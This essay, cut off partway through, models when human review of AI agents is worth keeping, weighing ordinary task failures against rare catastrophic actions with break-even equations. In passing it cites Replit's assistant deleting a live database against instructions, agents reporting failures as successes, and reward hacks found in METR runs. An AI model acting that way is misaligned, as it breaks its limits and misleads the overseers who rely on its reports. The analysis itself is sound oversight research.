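# Task failures, irreversible actions and the break-even point for removing human review from AI agents

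## Two kinds of failure and the choice to remove human review

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code, changing files or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses nearly the same definition and acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one. An agent may run a wrong command before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until a person acts on it, so many users have a person check what the agent does. Checking takes time and money, and as agents get better it catches fewer mistakes for the same effort, so at some point a company may do better without it. That point depends on how often the agent fails and on which kind of failure one counts.

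A task usually begins with a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the bug that crashes the invoice page". A language model reads the request and proposes a step, perhaps opening a file. Software around the model carries out the step and returns the result, and the model proposes another. *CASEL* (2026) proposes a way to choose which agent actions need a check. In its account, the agent proposes one tool call at each step, based on its history (the user's objective, what it has observed and what it has done so far). That call can be wrong for the task, against policy or out of date with the state of the system. A task may involve a handful of such calls or several hundred.

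### Where a person can step in

Human review here means that a person checks an agent's actions or output before they take effect. It comes in several forms.

A person can approve each action an agent takes. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, long worked this way by default. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry lists permission requests for running shell commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting directory. Alternatively, the agent can work alone and a person can check the finished product. In software, that product is often a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that a colleague reads before merging them into the main program. A person can also watch the agent as it runs and interrupt when something looks wrong.

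Programmers do more than this in practice. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. Besides watching agents and reading their output, the developers set limits before the agent started and planned the work with it. That preparation can make failures less likely, but the calculation that follows counts only catching a failure already on its way as review.

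The forms of review differ in when the person can act, which for some failures matters more than how carefully they look. Reviewing a finished pull request can stop a bad code change, but it cannot undo an email the agent sent along the way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) states that if the agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the person receives a notification but has no control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, so people must also supervise agents while they run.

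*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which on the whole favours oversight, acknowledges that supervision of that sort can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work by itself. Approving each step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and in 67% on highly complex ones. Among Claude Code users, newcomers let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests a shift from approving actions to watching the agent work.

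In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would by default have an automated classifier screen actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. One reason was approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "yes" without reading. Engineers at Adobe and Nuro, which had already adopted the mode, still receive finished pull requests to read, and Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. Removing review therefore nearly always means removing one form of it for one class of task.

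*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests relaxing human approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated reliability. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify what the agent should be reliable at.

### Ordinary failures and catastrophic actions

An ordinary failure is a task done wrongly or not at all, where redoing the work repairs the damage. For example, someone asks an agent for a sales summary and the agent adds up the wrong column. The person notices, asks again, and loses twenty minutes. The probability of an ordinary failure per task is *p*.

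A catastrophic action is a harmful action that is impossible to undo or would cost much more to undo than the task would cost to redo. For example, an agent asked to clear out old test files might delete the only copy of the company's customer records, and running the task again would not bring them back. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions. The probability of a catastrophic action per task is *q*.

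Real harm comes in degrees, and the line between the two kinds of failure is partly a matter of convention. Anthropic graded the severity of Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10. The definition used here divides this scale by the cost of repair. Irreversibility alone would be too broad a criterion. Anthropic's usage study classed 0.8% of agent actions as apparently irreversible, with an email to a customer as its example, and most emails to customers do no harm. The 0.8% is also a share of single actions, as judged by Claude, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of *q*.

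The usual way of grading agents doesn't separate the two kinds of failure. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) typically yields one number, the share of tasks completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects that a harmless formatting error and a deleted file lower this number equally. Suppose two agents each complete 99% of 100,000 tasks. The first agent's 1,000 failures are all botched summaries, while the second's are 999 botched summaries and one destroyed database. Both agents score 99%, but the difference between them would matter to most companies.

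A catastrophic action can also go unrecorded as a failure. An agent can fix the invoice page as asked and, while doing so, post the customer list to a public website. A test that checks only the invoice page would record a success. An agent with a perfect completion score could therefore still have a *q* above zero, so *q* is not simply a small part of *p*.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore scored harm separately. They ran 15 models on two benchmarks, one for general assistant work and one for simulated airline customer service, and had a language model judge whether the agents broke rules such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which a company can usually correct, and severe violations were rare. These results are reassuring,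 but the customer-service benchmark had only 26 tasks after the team dropped those with known errors.

Software engineers faced the same problem before AI agents existed. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from Google's handbook on running large services, compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. In one, profile pictures sometimes fail to load. In the other, the app shows one user's private contacts to someone else. Both faults may produce the same number of errors, but Google's engineers would fix the pictures promptly and would consider taking the entire service down over the leak.

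### Nines, and how hard they are to get

Engineers often express reliability in "nines". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9% of the time has three, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. A system with failure rate *x* has −log₁₀(*x*) nines, so an agent that fails on 5% of its tasks has about 1.3.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per 100,000 tasks |
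|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 1 |

The same scale works for both kinds of failure, as long as the kind is specified. An agent might have one nine against ordinary failures and five against catastrophic actions. Aviation already counts catastrophic errors separately from ordinary failures such as late departures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or nine nines per hour.

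The best-known statement about nines and AI agents comes from Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who worked on self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving cars had taken so long. Karpathy answered that it is "a march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He said that in his roughly five years at Tesla, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more still to go. He had taken a flawless ride in a Waymo car around 2014, and more than a decade later he did not consider the problem solved.

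If each additional nine takes the same amount of work, the work needed to avoid each failure rises quickly. Going from one nine to two removes 9,000 failures per 100,000 tasks, while going from four to five removes nine, so each failure avoided in the later step takes a thousand times as much work. Google's engineers give a steeper estimate. In their experience, one increment of reliability may cost 100 times more than the one before. They were writing about services that become more reliable through spare machines and engineers' time, and Karpathy about a system that improves as people find and patch its odd cases, so both could be right about their own field. Neither offers measurements, and Karpathy was unsure how many nines his team had gained, so his claim of constant work is best treated as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb.

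Karpathy said the long march through the nines is for jobs in which failure does too much harm, such as driving. He included production software, since a mistake there can leak the personal data of millions of people, and he thought the possible damage from software "almost unbounded". He excluded casual programming, where nobody is hurt if the result breaks. The nines could refer to either failed tasks or disasters. A demo that "works 90% of the time" is measured by completed tasks, while the reason for wanting the fifth nine is to prevent rare disasters. The two rates are close in driving, because a car that handles a junction wrongly may hit someone, but they can be very different for an agent doing office work.

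He also said that driverless car companies run teleoperation centres, so in some sense they have only moved the person out of sight, though he added that he had no inside knowledge of how Waymo works. His point applies directly to human review of AI agents.

His view of agents has since changed. In the interview he said that they "just don't work" as replacements for an employee or an intern. By late February 2026, in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted, he was saying that coding agents had basically begun to work the previous December, which he attributed to better quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* called this a dramatic reversal. The change is about finishing tasks (*p*). Better coherence may well lower *q* too, but tenacity could raise or lower it, since an agent that does not give up when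 a command fails will try other commands.

### Which rate decides?

For a given kind of task and form of review, review is worth keeping as long as the losses it prevents exceed its cost. Both *p* and *q* contribute to those losses, and both may fall as agents improve. The question is which of them would still be too high to justify removing review once the other had fallen far enough.

One view is that the choice to remove human review depends on the rate of ordinary failures. These happen every day, and most of what a reviewer catches is bad work. An agent that gets one task in ten wrong, with no warning of which one, may be a useful assistant, but few people would let it work without review, even if it could never do lasting harm.

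The other answer is the rate of catastrophic actions. A company can absorb many retries because the cost of each is small and known, but a single leaked database may wipe out all the money the agent has saved. On this view, the company keeps the reviewer long after the agent has become good at its job, as insurance against the one task in many thousands that ends in catastrophe.

### Expected loss

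Both intuitions compare something frequent and cheap with something rare and dear, and to weigh them one needs a common unit. Expected loss supplies it: the probability of each bad outcome times its cost, summed over the outcomes. With purely illustrative figures, for an agent that nobody reviews:

- Ordinary failures: 5 in 100 tasks × $20 each = $1.00 per task
- Catastrophic actions: 1 in 100,000 tasks × $100,000 each = $1.00 per task

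The expected loss is $2.00 per task, and half of it comes from an event that most people who use the agent will never see. Halving either rate saves 50 cents per task. But halving *p* would raise the success rate from 95% to 97.5%, which would show up on any benchmark, while halving *q* would not change the success rate.

Researchers on agents have adopted much the same calculation. *CASEL* multiplies the probability that each action is wrong by the consequence if it is, then adds the results across the steps of a task. This addition is valid even when a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next more likely. Google's handbook values reliability in a similar way. For a service with $1 million in revenue, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so the improvement is not worth making if it costs more than that. Google's example assumes that every request has equal value, but agent failures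 differ in their consequences.

The break-even calculation applies to irreversible harm too, though some people doubt that it should. Even a deletion has a finite cost, which depends on backups, logs and compensation. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, originally argued that no improvement in an error rate could justify letting an AI system publish without review, because mistakes in publishing cost far more. It withdrew the claim after a critic pointed out the flaw. If a wrong publication costs 10,000 times as much as a wrong review, an error rate 10,000 times lower gives the same expected loss, so the threshold is stricter but still exists.

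They did keep one rule outside the calculation, that final responsibility must lie with a human or with an override on record. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar reservation. They calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity and subtracting the result from one. They then leave that score out of their overall reliability average and treat any worsening as a hard limit, because an average can hide the 1% of cases that do terrible damage. The same concern applies to expected loss. A large company can rely on an average, but a small one that a single $100,000 loss would bankrupt should enter a larger figure for that loss than the invoice shows.

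The $2.00 is only half of the comparison, because review costs money and reviewers miss errors. For software that reads figures off financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) compares the expected loss from accepting a figure unchecked with the cost of checking it plus the expected loss from errors that remain after the check.

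## The break-even equation

The only change needed to apply that comparison to an AI agent is a separate term for each of its two kinds of failure, because they have separate rates and very different costs.

### The cost of a task with and without review

Suppose the agent works without review. With probability *p* it commits an ordinary failure, which someone discovers later, perhaps when a customer complains, and which costs *F* to put right. With probability *q* it takes a catastrophic action, which costs *L* on average. The expected loss per task is:

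*p*·*F* + *q*·*L*

With review, the company pays *r* for every task, including the tasks with nothing wrong. In return, the reviewer stops a share *d_f* of the ordinary failures and a share *d_c* of the catastrophic actions. These shares are the catch rates. The agent still has to redo the work after an ordinary failure, but a failure caught in time costs less than *F*, and *D* stands for the difference. Leaving out the small cost of redoing a task after the reviewer has stopped a catastrophic action, the expected cost per task is now:

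*r* + *p*·(*F* − *d_f*·*D*) + *q*·(1 − *d_c*)·*L*

Subtracting this from the cost without review gives what the company saves by reviewing, *p*·*d_f*·*D* + *q*·*d_c*·*L* − *r*. When the saving is negative, review costs more than it prevents. The company should therefore remove review when:

*p*·*d_f*·*D* + *q*·*d_c*·*L* < *r*

The left side is the loss that review prevents on an average task. *F* drops out, as does every failure the reviewer would have missed, because the company pays for those with or without review.

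Factories had a version of this rule for a single kind of failure long before AI agents. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it with examples from *Out of the Crisis*, by the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. A television maker can test a circuit for $0.30, and a bad circuit that gets into a set costs $30 to repair, so testing saves money only if more than 1% of circuits are bad. Only 0.015% were bad, but the company tested them all, wasting about $0.30 on each, or nearly $18 per set. In a department store, checking a transaction costs $0.25 and correcting a mistake later costs $500, so the break-even rate is 0.05%. The store got only 0.1% of transactions wrong, but that was above the break-even rate, so checking every one saved money. Deming's answer is always to inspect everything or nothing, because if inspecting one item saves money on average, inspecting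 each of the others does too.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives a rule that allows for errors the reviewer misses, whereas Deming assumed that inspection finds every defect. Checking a figure saves money if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of the check divided by the loss from an error. With a 30-cent check and a $30 loss, the check has to lower the error rate by more than one percentage point. If the reviewer leaves as many errors as the software made, the check loses money whatever it costs.

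### The limit for each failure rate

The running example is an agent that maintains a company's software and holds production credentials, the passwords and keys that let it change live systems. All the figures are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Cost of reviewing one task, delay included | $5 |
| *D* | Extra cost of an ordinary failure that slips through | $50 |
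| *d_f* | Share of ordinary failures that review stops | 0.8 |
| *L* | Average loss from a catastrophic action that nobody stops | $500,000 |
| *d_c* | Share of catastrophic actions that review stops | 0.5 |

If this agent never took a catastrophic action, the company could remove review as soon as *p*·*d_f*·*D* fell below *r*. That gives the limit for ordinary failures:

*p*\* = *r* / (*d_f*·*D*) = $5 / $40 = 12.5%, or 0.9 nines

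If the agent never failed in an ordinary way, the same step would give the limit for catastrophic actions:

*q*\* = *r* / (*d_c*·*L*) = $5 / $250,000 = 1 in 50,000, or 4.7 nines

So the company could stop reviewing an agent that fails one task in ten, provided it never does lasting harm. If an agent made no ordinary mistakes, the company could stop reviewing it only if it took a catastrophic action less than once per 50,000 tasks on average.

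The limits are 3.8 nines apart. Since nines are logarithms, the gap is the logarithm of *p*\*/*q*\*, which simplifies to:

gap in nines = log₁₀(*d_c*·*L* / (*d_f*·*D*)) = log₁₀(6,250) ≈ 3.8

The ratio between the two limits does not depend on the cost of review, *r*. If better tools cut *r* from $5 to $1, both limits become five times stricter (2.5% and 1 in 250,000). Cheaper review therefore keeps people involved for longer, because it is worth paying for even when there are fewer failures to catch.

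The gap depends partly on the catch rates. If reviewers were equally good at stopping both kinds of failure, the gap would be exactly four nines. In the example they miss half the catastrophic actions, which makes *q*\* less strict because poor review stops being worth its price sooner. *q*\* marks that break-even point, not a safe rate of catastrophic actions.

### Which limit binds

When review can be removed depends on how close each of an agent's two failure rates is to its own limit. The 3.8-nine gap between the limits doesn't by itself mean that catastrophic actions decide this, because the agent's actual rates may be just as far apart. For example, an agent fixing a typo on a web page has many chances to do the job badly and few to destroy anything.

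Dividing the rule by *r* puts both rates on a common scale. Review can go when:

*p*/*p*\* + *q*/*q*\* < 1

Each term in the equation is the loss that review prevents from one kind of failure, divided by the cost of review. The limit with the larger term is the binding one. Suppose the software agent has *p* = 10% and *q* = 1 in 100,000. Review then prevents $4.00 of ordinary losses and $2.50 of catastrophic losses per task. Review costs $5, so the terms are 0.8 and 0.5. Each rate is within its own limit, but the terms add up to 1.3. The company should keep the reviewer because it pays $5 to avoid $6.50 in losses. The limit on ordinary failures is the binding one here, even though the limit on catastrophic actions is thousands of times stricter.

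The company can fix this by reducing *p* to 6.25% with *q* unchanged, or by reducing *q* to 1 in 250,000 with *p* unchanged. It has this choice only because both shares are below 1. If either share exceeds 1, the corresponding rate has to fall, however much the other improves.

| *p* | *q* | Share used by ordinary failures | Share used by catastrophic actions | Sum | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
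| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 | Keep |
| 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Remove |
| 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.08 | 2.50 | 2.58 | Keep |
| 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.60 | 0.05 | 1.65 | Keep |

The agent with *p* = 1% and *q* = 1 in 20,000 has two nines against ordinary failures, well above the 0.9 it needs, and 4.3 against catastrophic actions, short of the 4.7 it needs, so catastrophic actions still bind. A quicker test needs no budget. Ordinary failures bind if the agent commits more than 6,250 of them for every catastrophic action, and below that ratio catastrophic actions bind. The agent with *p* = 10% and *q* = 1 in 100,000 commits 10,000 ordinary failures for every catastrophic action, so ordinary failures bind.

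On a chart with *p* on one axis and *q* on the other, the break-even points form a straight line from *p*\* to *q*\*. The line cuts the rectangle of individually acceptable rates in half, and a company that checks each rate only against its own limit will remove review too early if its rates fall in the upper half. A company that prefers two separate targets can set each at half its limit, here 6.25% and 1 in 100,000. It will sometimes keep review longer than it needs to, but won't remove it too early.

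*The End of Code Review* (2026) contends that software teams have already passed the break-even point. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and as AI systems check every change, fewer defects remain for a person to find. This is a good argument about the number of defects, but the break-even point also depends on how much harm each defect causes. With the agent that fails at 1% of tasks, a reviewer would catch an ordinary failure in fewer than one task in a hundred and might well feel useless. Review would still prevent $12.90 of losses per task, nearly all of it from catastrophic actions the reviewer almost never sees. To show that review no longer pays, one would also have to show that reviewers now prevent very little catastrophic harm.

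Solving the equation for the price of review gives the most that the company should pay for it, which is $6.50 for the agent at 10% and 1 in 100,000. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) does this for payment fraud, using the human reviewers' catch rate and the actual value of the transactions that the software got wrong. Its formula also counts as a benefit of automation the frauds that the software blocks but a reviewer would have let through. The equation for agents has no such term, but would need one if reviewers sometimes overrule an agent that was right.

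### What a single penalty leaves out

*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes a cost formula for agents that work through a business process one decision at a time. For each case, such as an item on a purchase order, the formula adds up a cost *c_A* for every decision the agent makes alone, a higher cost *c_H* for every decision it passes to a person, and a penalty λ for every wrong decision it makes alone. Letting the agent decide alone more often saves on *c_H* but adds to the penalties. This is the same trade-off as in the break-even equation, except that every error costs λ.

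Pal and Bhattacharya tested their approach on a public log of how a multinational company ordered and paid for goods, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. From the earliest 80% of cases they built a simulated agent, which is a table of frequencies and not a language model. In each situation the agent picks the step that most often came next, but it passes the decision to a person if the situation is rare in the data, past practice varied too much, or the sums are large. They then ran it on the remaining 20% of cases and counted a decision as correct if it matched what the company had done next.

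At a middle setting, the agent got 63.7% of its own decisions right, close to the 67.5% predicted from the earlier cases. It completed 49.6% of cases without an error, with 2.26 decisions per case going to a person, and 16.1% of cases with no error and no human involvement. These figures are not estimates of *p* for a current AI agent, because the simulated agent was deliberately simple and any departure from past practice counted as a mistake, even a harmless one. The study is better evidence that the share of acceptable steps can be a poor guide to the share of acceptable tasks. In the full log, 72.2% of decisions were predictable and low-risk enough for the agent to make alone, but only 49.6% of cases consisted entirely of such decisions. This is why *p* and *q* in the break-even equation are rates per task.

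Pal and Bhattacharya put no money values in their formula, but their published figures also allow a rough break-even calculation. Between their strictest and loosest reported settings, human decisions fell from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, and the share of cases completed correctly fell from 55.6% to 45.2%. The strictest setting therefore used about 11 more human decisions for each additional correct case. If each decision costs $5, for example, the extra review is worth paying for when a failed case costs more than about $54. This estimate favors review because the study counted every decision passed to a person as correct.

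Failures vary widely in cost. Some can be fixed with an email to the supplier, while a few might send a large payment to a fraudster. Setting λ to the average cost gives the right total for only one particular mix of errors. In the running example, with *p* = 10% and *q* = 1 in 100,000, review prevents $6.50 in losses per task, or about $65 per failure. Suppose a new version of the agent fails at only 1% of tasks but takes a catastrophic action in 1 of 40,000. With a single penalty of $65 per failure, review would seem to prevent only 65 cents in losses per task, and the company would drop it. With separate terms for ordinary failures and catastrophic actions, the company would see that review prevents $6.65 per task and is still worth its $5 cost.

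Pal and Bhattacharya's agent considers the value of a transaction when deciding whether to ask a person. But their score rises with the logarithm of the value, so a $1,000 transaction would score about half as much as a $1,000,000 one. Value is also a poor measure of irreversibility, because a company may be able to cancel a very large order with a phone call. They acknowledge that a real deployment should include the cost of errors more directly. Better weights would not fix the limitations of the event log, however. The simulated agent can choose only steps the company had already recorded, so it could never delete the supplier database, and the data do not show how often a real agent would.

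*CASEL* avoids the single penalty by giving each proposed action its own consequence score between 0 and 1. It then chooses whether to run the action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, seek approval or abandon it. This fits agents better, but the score has to cover a wide range. If losing the database scores 1, an ordinary failure in the running example scores 0.0001, so overestimating the score of a routine action by 0.01 would make it look about a hundred times too dangerous.

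### Whether to run the agent at all

The break-even equation compares review with no review for an agent that is going to run in any case. Whether it should run without review is a separate question. Let *V* be the value of a completed task, less the cost of running the agent. Running it unreviewed is worthwhile only if:

*V* > *p*·*F* + *q*·*L*

This test counts the whole expected loss, including failures a reviewer would have missed, so it does not depend on the catch rates. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $60 if uncaught and $10 if a reviewer catches it (again illustrative, and consistent with *D* = $50). At *p* = 10% and *q* = 1 in 100,000, the expected loss without review is $6 + $5 = $11 per task. With review, the total is $9.50, including $5 for the reviewer. If a task is worth $20, the agent is worth running either way, and review saves $1.50 per task. At $10, the agent is worth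 running only with review, and at $9 the company should do the work some other way.

The two tests can give very different answers when review is poor. Suppose an agent takes a catastrophic action in 1 of 1,000 tasks and reviewers stop only 1 in 200 of those actions. Review then prevents $2.50 of catastrophic loss per task. If *p* is 5%, it prevents another $2.00. The total of $4.50 is less than the $5 that review costs, so the break-even equation favors removing review. But the agent causes an expected loss of $503 per task, so the company should switch it off unless its work is extraordinarily valuable.

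Accident law has a similar test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand held that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent. This is the Hand formula, *B* < *P*·*L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of injury and *L* is the resulting loss. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, points out that *P* has to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of injury, since few precautions remove a risk entirely. For an agent's catastrophic actions, that reduction is *q*·*d_c*, and *P*·*L* becomes the second term of the break-even equation.

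Weil objects that people can pass this test and still impose too much risk on others. A driver who takes every reasonable precaution may still hit a pedestrian, and courts do not ask whether the trip was worth making. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls the precautions the level of care and the amount of driving the level of activity. If the law holds people liable only for carelessness, they choose the right amount of care but do too much of the risky activity, because they don't pay for the harm that remains. For an agent, review is the care and the number of tasks is the activity. A company that makes the right review decision for each task can still run the agent on too many tasks.

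### When the equation holds

The equation, like Deming's rule, works only if failure rates are stable. SPC for Excel warns that a factory that stops inspecting must still sample enough to know that its supplier's process is under control. For an agent, a new model, a new tool or a different kind of request could suddenly change both rates. Even when the rates are stable, an average can be misleading. If an agent fails at 5% of routine fixes and 40% of database migrations, and migrations are a tenth of its work, its average *p* is 8.5%. That average is below the 12.5% limit, but the rate for migrations is far above it, so a company should apply the equation to each class of task separately.

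The rates may also never fall far enough. Papadakis, a specialist in inspection technology, examined several manufacturing cases and found that Deming's criterion matched practice. Deming aimed to improve each process until full inspection could stop, but in several of the cases this hadn't happened after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

The equation multiplies catch rates by failure rates, so the two matter equally, but the catch rates are often guesses. *READY or Not* (2026) recalculated which business agents qualified for deployment under different assumptions about how often human review succeeds. The assumption about review, rather than the agents' capability, determined how much of the reliability range was achievable. Measuring catch rates would be much better than assuming them.

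The company also has to know the average loss *L*. If the true figure in the running example is $5 million rather than $500,000, *q*\* falls from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000, which is ten times stricter. Past incidents may be a poor guide to the average if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest.

Finally, the person who decides has to bear the loss. Suppose a catastrophic action does $500,000 of damage, but the company pays only $50,000 and customers whose data leaked bear the rest. The company's own *q*\* is then 1 in 5,000, ten times looser than the limit for everyone affected. Shavell describes an extreme version called the "judgment-proof problem", in which a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, because others bear any damage beyond the value of its assets.

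Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. In their economic model, the cost of automating work falls much faster than the cost of checking it, so it becomes rational for firms to deploy agents without checking their work and leave part of the risk to others. The result is theoretical, and they do not measure how often firms do this. Among other remedies, they propose liability rules that make firms pay for these losses. In the running example, full liability would bring the company's *L* back to $500,000 and its *q*\* back to 1 in 50,000, as long as the company could pay.

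## What ordinary task failures cost

In the running example, an ordinary failure that slips past the reviewer costs the company $50 more than one the reviewer stops, compared with $500,000 for a catastrophic action. The agent can retry a failed task only after a person or a test notices that the work is wrong. Ordinary failures are usually called cheap because the retry itself takes perhaps a dollar's worth of computing.

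### The cost of trying again

Suppose an attempt costs *a*, checking its result costs *k*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. Assume for now that the check is perfect and that a failed attempt says nothing about the next one. The company pays *a* + *k* for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − *s*, is back where it started. If *C* is the expected cost of one correct result, then:

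*C* = *a* + *k* + (1 − *s*)·*C*, which gives *C* = (*a* + *k*)/*s*

The figures in the table are illustrative. Each attempt costs $1, and checking each result costs $20 if a person does it or 10 cents if an automatic test does.

| Success rate | Cost per correct result, $20 check | Cost per correct result, 10-cent check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $210.00 | $11.00 |
| 50% | $42.00 | $2.20 |
| 80% | $26.25 | $1.38 |
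| 99% | $21.21 | $1.11 |

When a person checks the work, raising an agent's success rate from 80% to 99% removes 19 of every 20 failures but saves only $5.04 per correct result. Halving the price of the check at 80% would save $12.50. An agent that fails nine times in ten but is checked by a ten-cent test costs about half as much per correct result as one that fails once in a hundred and is checked by a person. Programmers often have such tests already, which may be one reason they adopted agents early.

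The company could also skip the check. If an uncaught failure costs $60, as in the running example, the 80% agent costs $13 per task unchecked: $1 for the attempt plus a one-in-five chance of losing $60. That is about half the $26.25 it costs to check and retry. Treating ordinary failures as cheap is reasonable here, as long as a failure really costs $60.

The formula leaves out a cost of retrying, which is that every attempt is another chance for a catastrophic action. Testing only the finished work does not prevent such actions. If the agent takes one in 1 of every 100,000 attempts and the loss is $500,000, the expected loss is $5 per attempt. That is about $6 per correct result at an 80% success rate, but $50 at 10%, because the agent then makes ten attempts on average for each success.

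### Checks that let bad work through

Now suppose the check passes one bad result in ten. Out of 100 attempts by the 80% agent, 80 are good and pass, and 20 are bad, of which two pass. The company accepts 82 results and two of them are wrong, or 2.4%. If *e* is the share of bad results that pass, and the check never rejects good work, the share of accepted work that is wrong is:

(1 − *s*)·*e* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)·*e*)

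The share of accepted results that are wrong is 0.1% for the 99% agent and 47% for the 10% agent, because repeated attempts keep giving bad work another chance to pass. Once each accepted wrong result is counted at $60, the 10% agent with the ten-cent test costs about $34 per accepted result, compared with $2.80 for the 80% agent with the same test. So a cheap check can make up for a poor agent only if it is also very accurate.

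Software tests can be much less accurate than this. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real software issues and scored it with tests written by the projects' own maintainers. The agent passed on 38% of the issues, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its code changes and judged none of them ready to merge as they stood. The sample is small and the model dates from early 2025, but a better model doesn't by itself make the tests more accurate.

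The easiest check is to ask the agent whether it has finished. But an agent might log in to a website, correctly take the "Logout" link as a sign of success, and then click it. It would then report that the login worked, even though it is now logged out. If an agent describes all its failures as successes, *e* is 1, and the share of wrong work that the company accepts from the 80% agent rises from 2.4% to 20%. A better check is to test the website itself against a condition that someone chose before the run and did not show to the agent.

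Even automatic scoring needs some human attention. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements it updates from time to time, that it scores tasks automatically but also searches the runs for reward hacks, where an agent gets the score without doing the work as intended. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR publishes a result.

### When the second attempt fails like the first

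The retry formula also assumes that a task the agent failed once is no harder than any other. METR has evidence against this. It runs each task six times, and on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents often succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, but the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time matter most for retries.

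If an agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. Three tries then complete 62.5% of tasks, compared with 87.5% if attempts were independent, and no number of tries completes more than 67%. If each attempt costs $21 and the agent stops after at most three, a correct result costs about $64, compared with the $42 that the formula gives.

After one failure, the chance that the agent will never complete the task is two in three. A second attempt succeeds only one time in six, so at $21 per attempt, each extra success costs $126. It may be cheaper to hand the task to a person after a single failure, or at least to change something, such as the instructions or the model, before trying again.

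### Errors over many steps

Failure is more likely on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, it completes a 100-step task correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To stay within the 12.5% limit on ordinary failures, it could average no more than about one mistake per 750 steps. This calculation is pessimistic for an agent that notices its mistakes, because a failed command usually returns an error message and the agent can try something else. It is about right for mistakes that produce no message.

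Checking partway through limits how much work is lost to an error. With a single check at the end, the 100-step task costs $21/0.37, or about $57 per correct result. Suppose a person instead checks after every ten steps, and the agent redoes only the steps since the last check when something is wrong. If each check costs a tenth as much because there is a tenth as much to read, the total falls to about $23. But if each check still costs the full $20, perhaps because the person has to stop other work and remember what the task was, the total rises to $222.

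Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where such checks should go. They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people looked at the final result, went back through the agent's steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there. In 5 of the 40 trials, they failed to identify an error. Two of these were hotel bookings, where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong. The other three were in the cooking game Overcooked, where people saw that the result was off but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself.

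Their model turns this sequence into expected time. From the last step that the user has confirmed, it considers each possible place for the next check. For each one it adds:

- the time to make the check;
- the expected time to finish from there, if all the steps so far are right;
- for each place where the first mistake could be, its probability times the time to find it, correct it, redo the later steps and finish the task.

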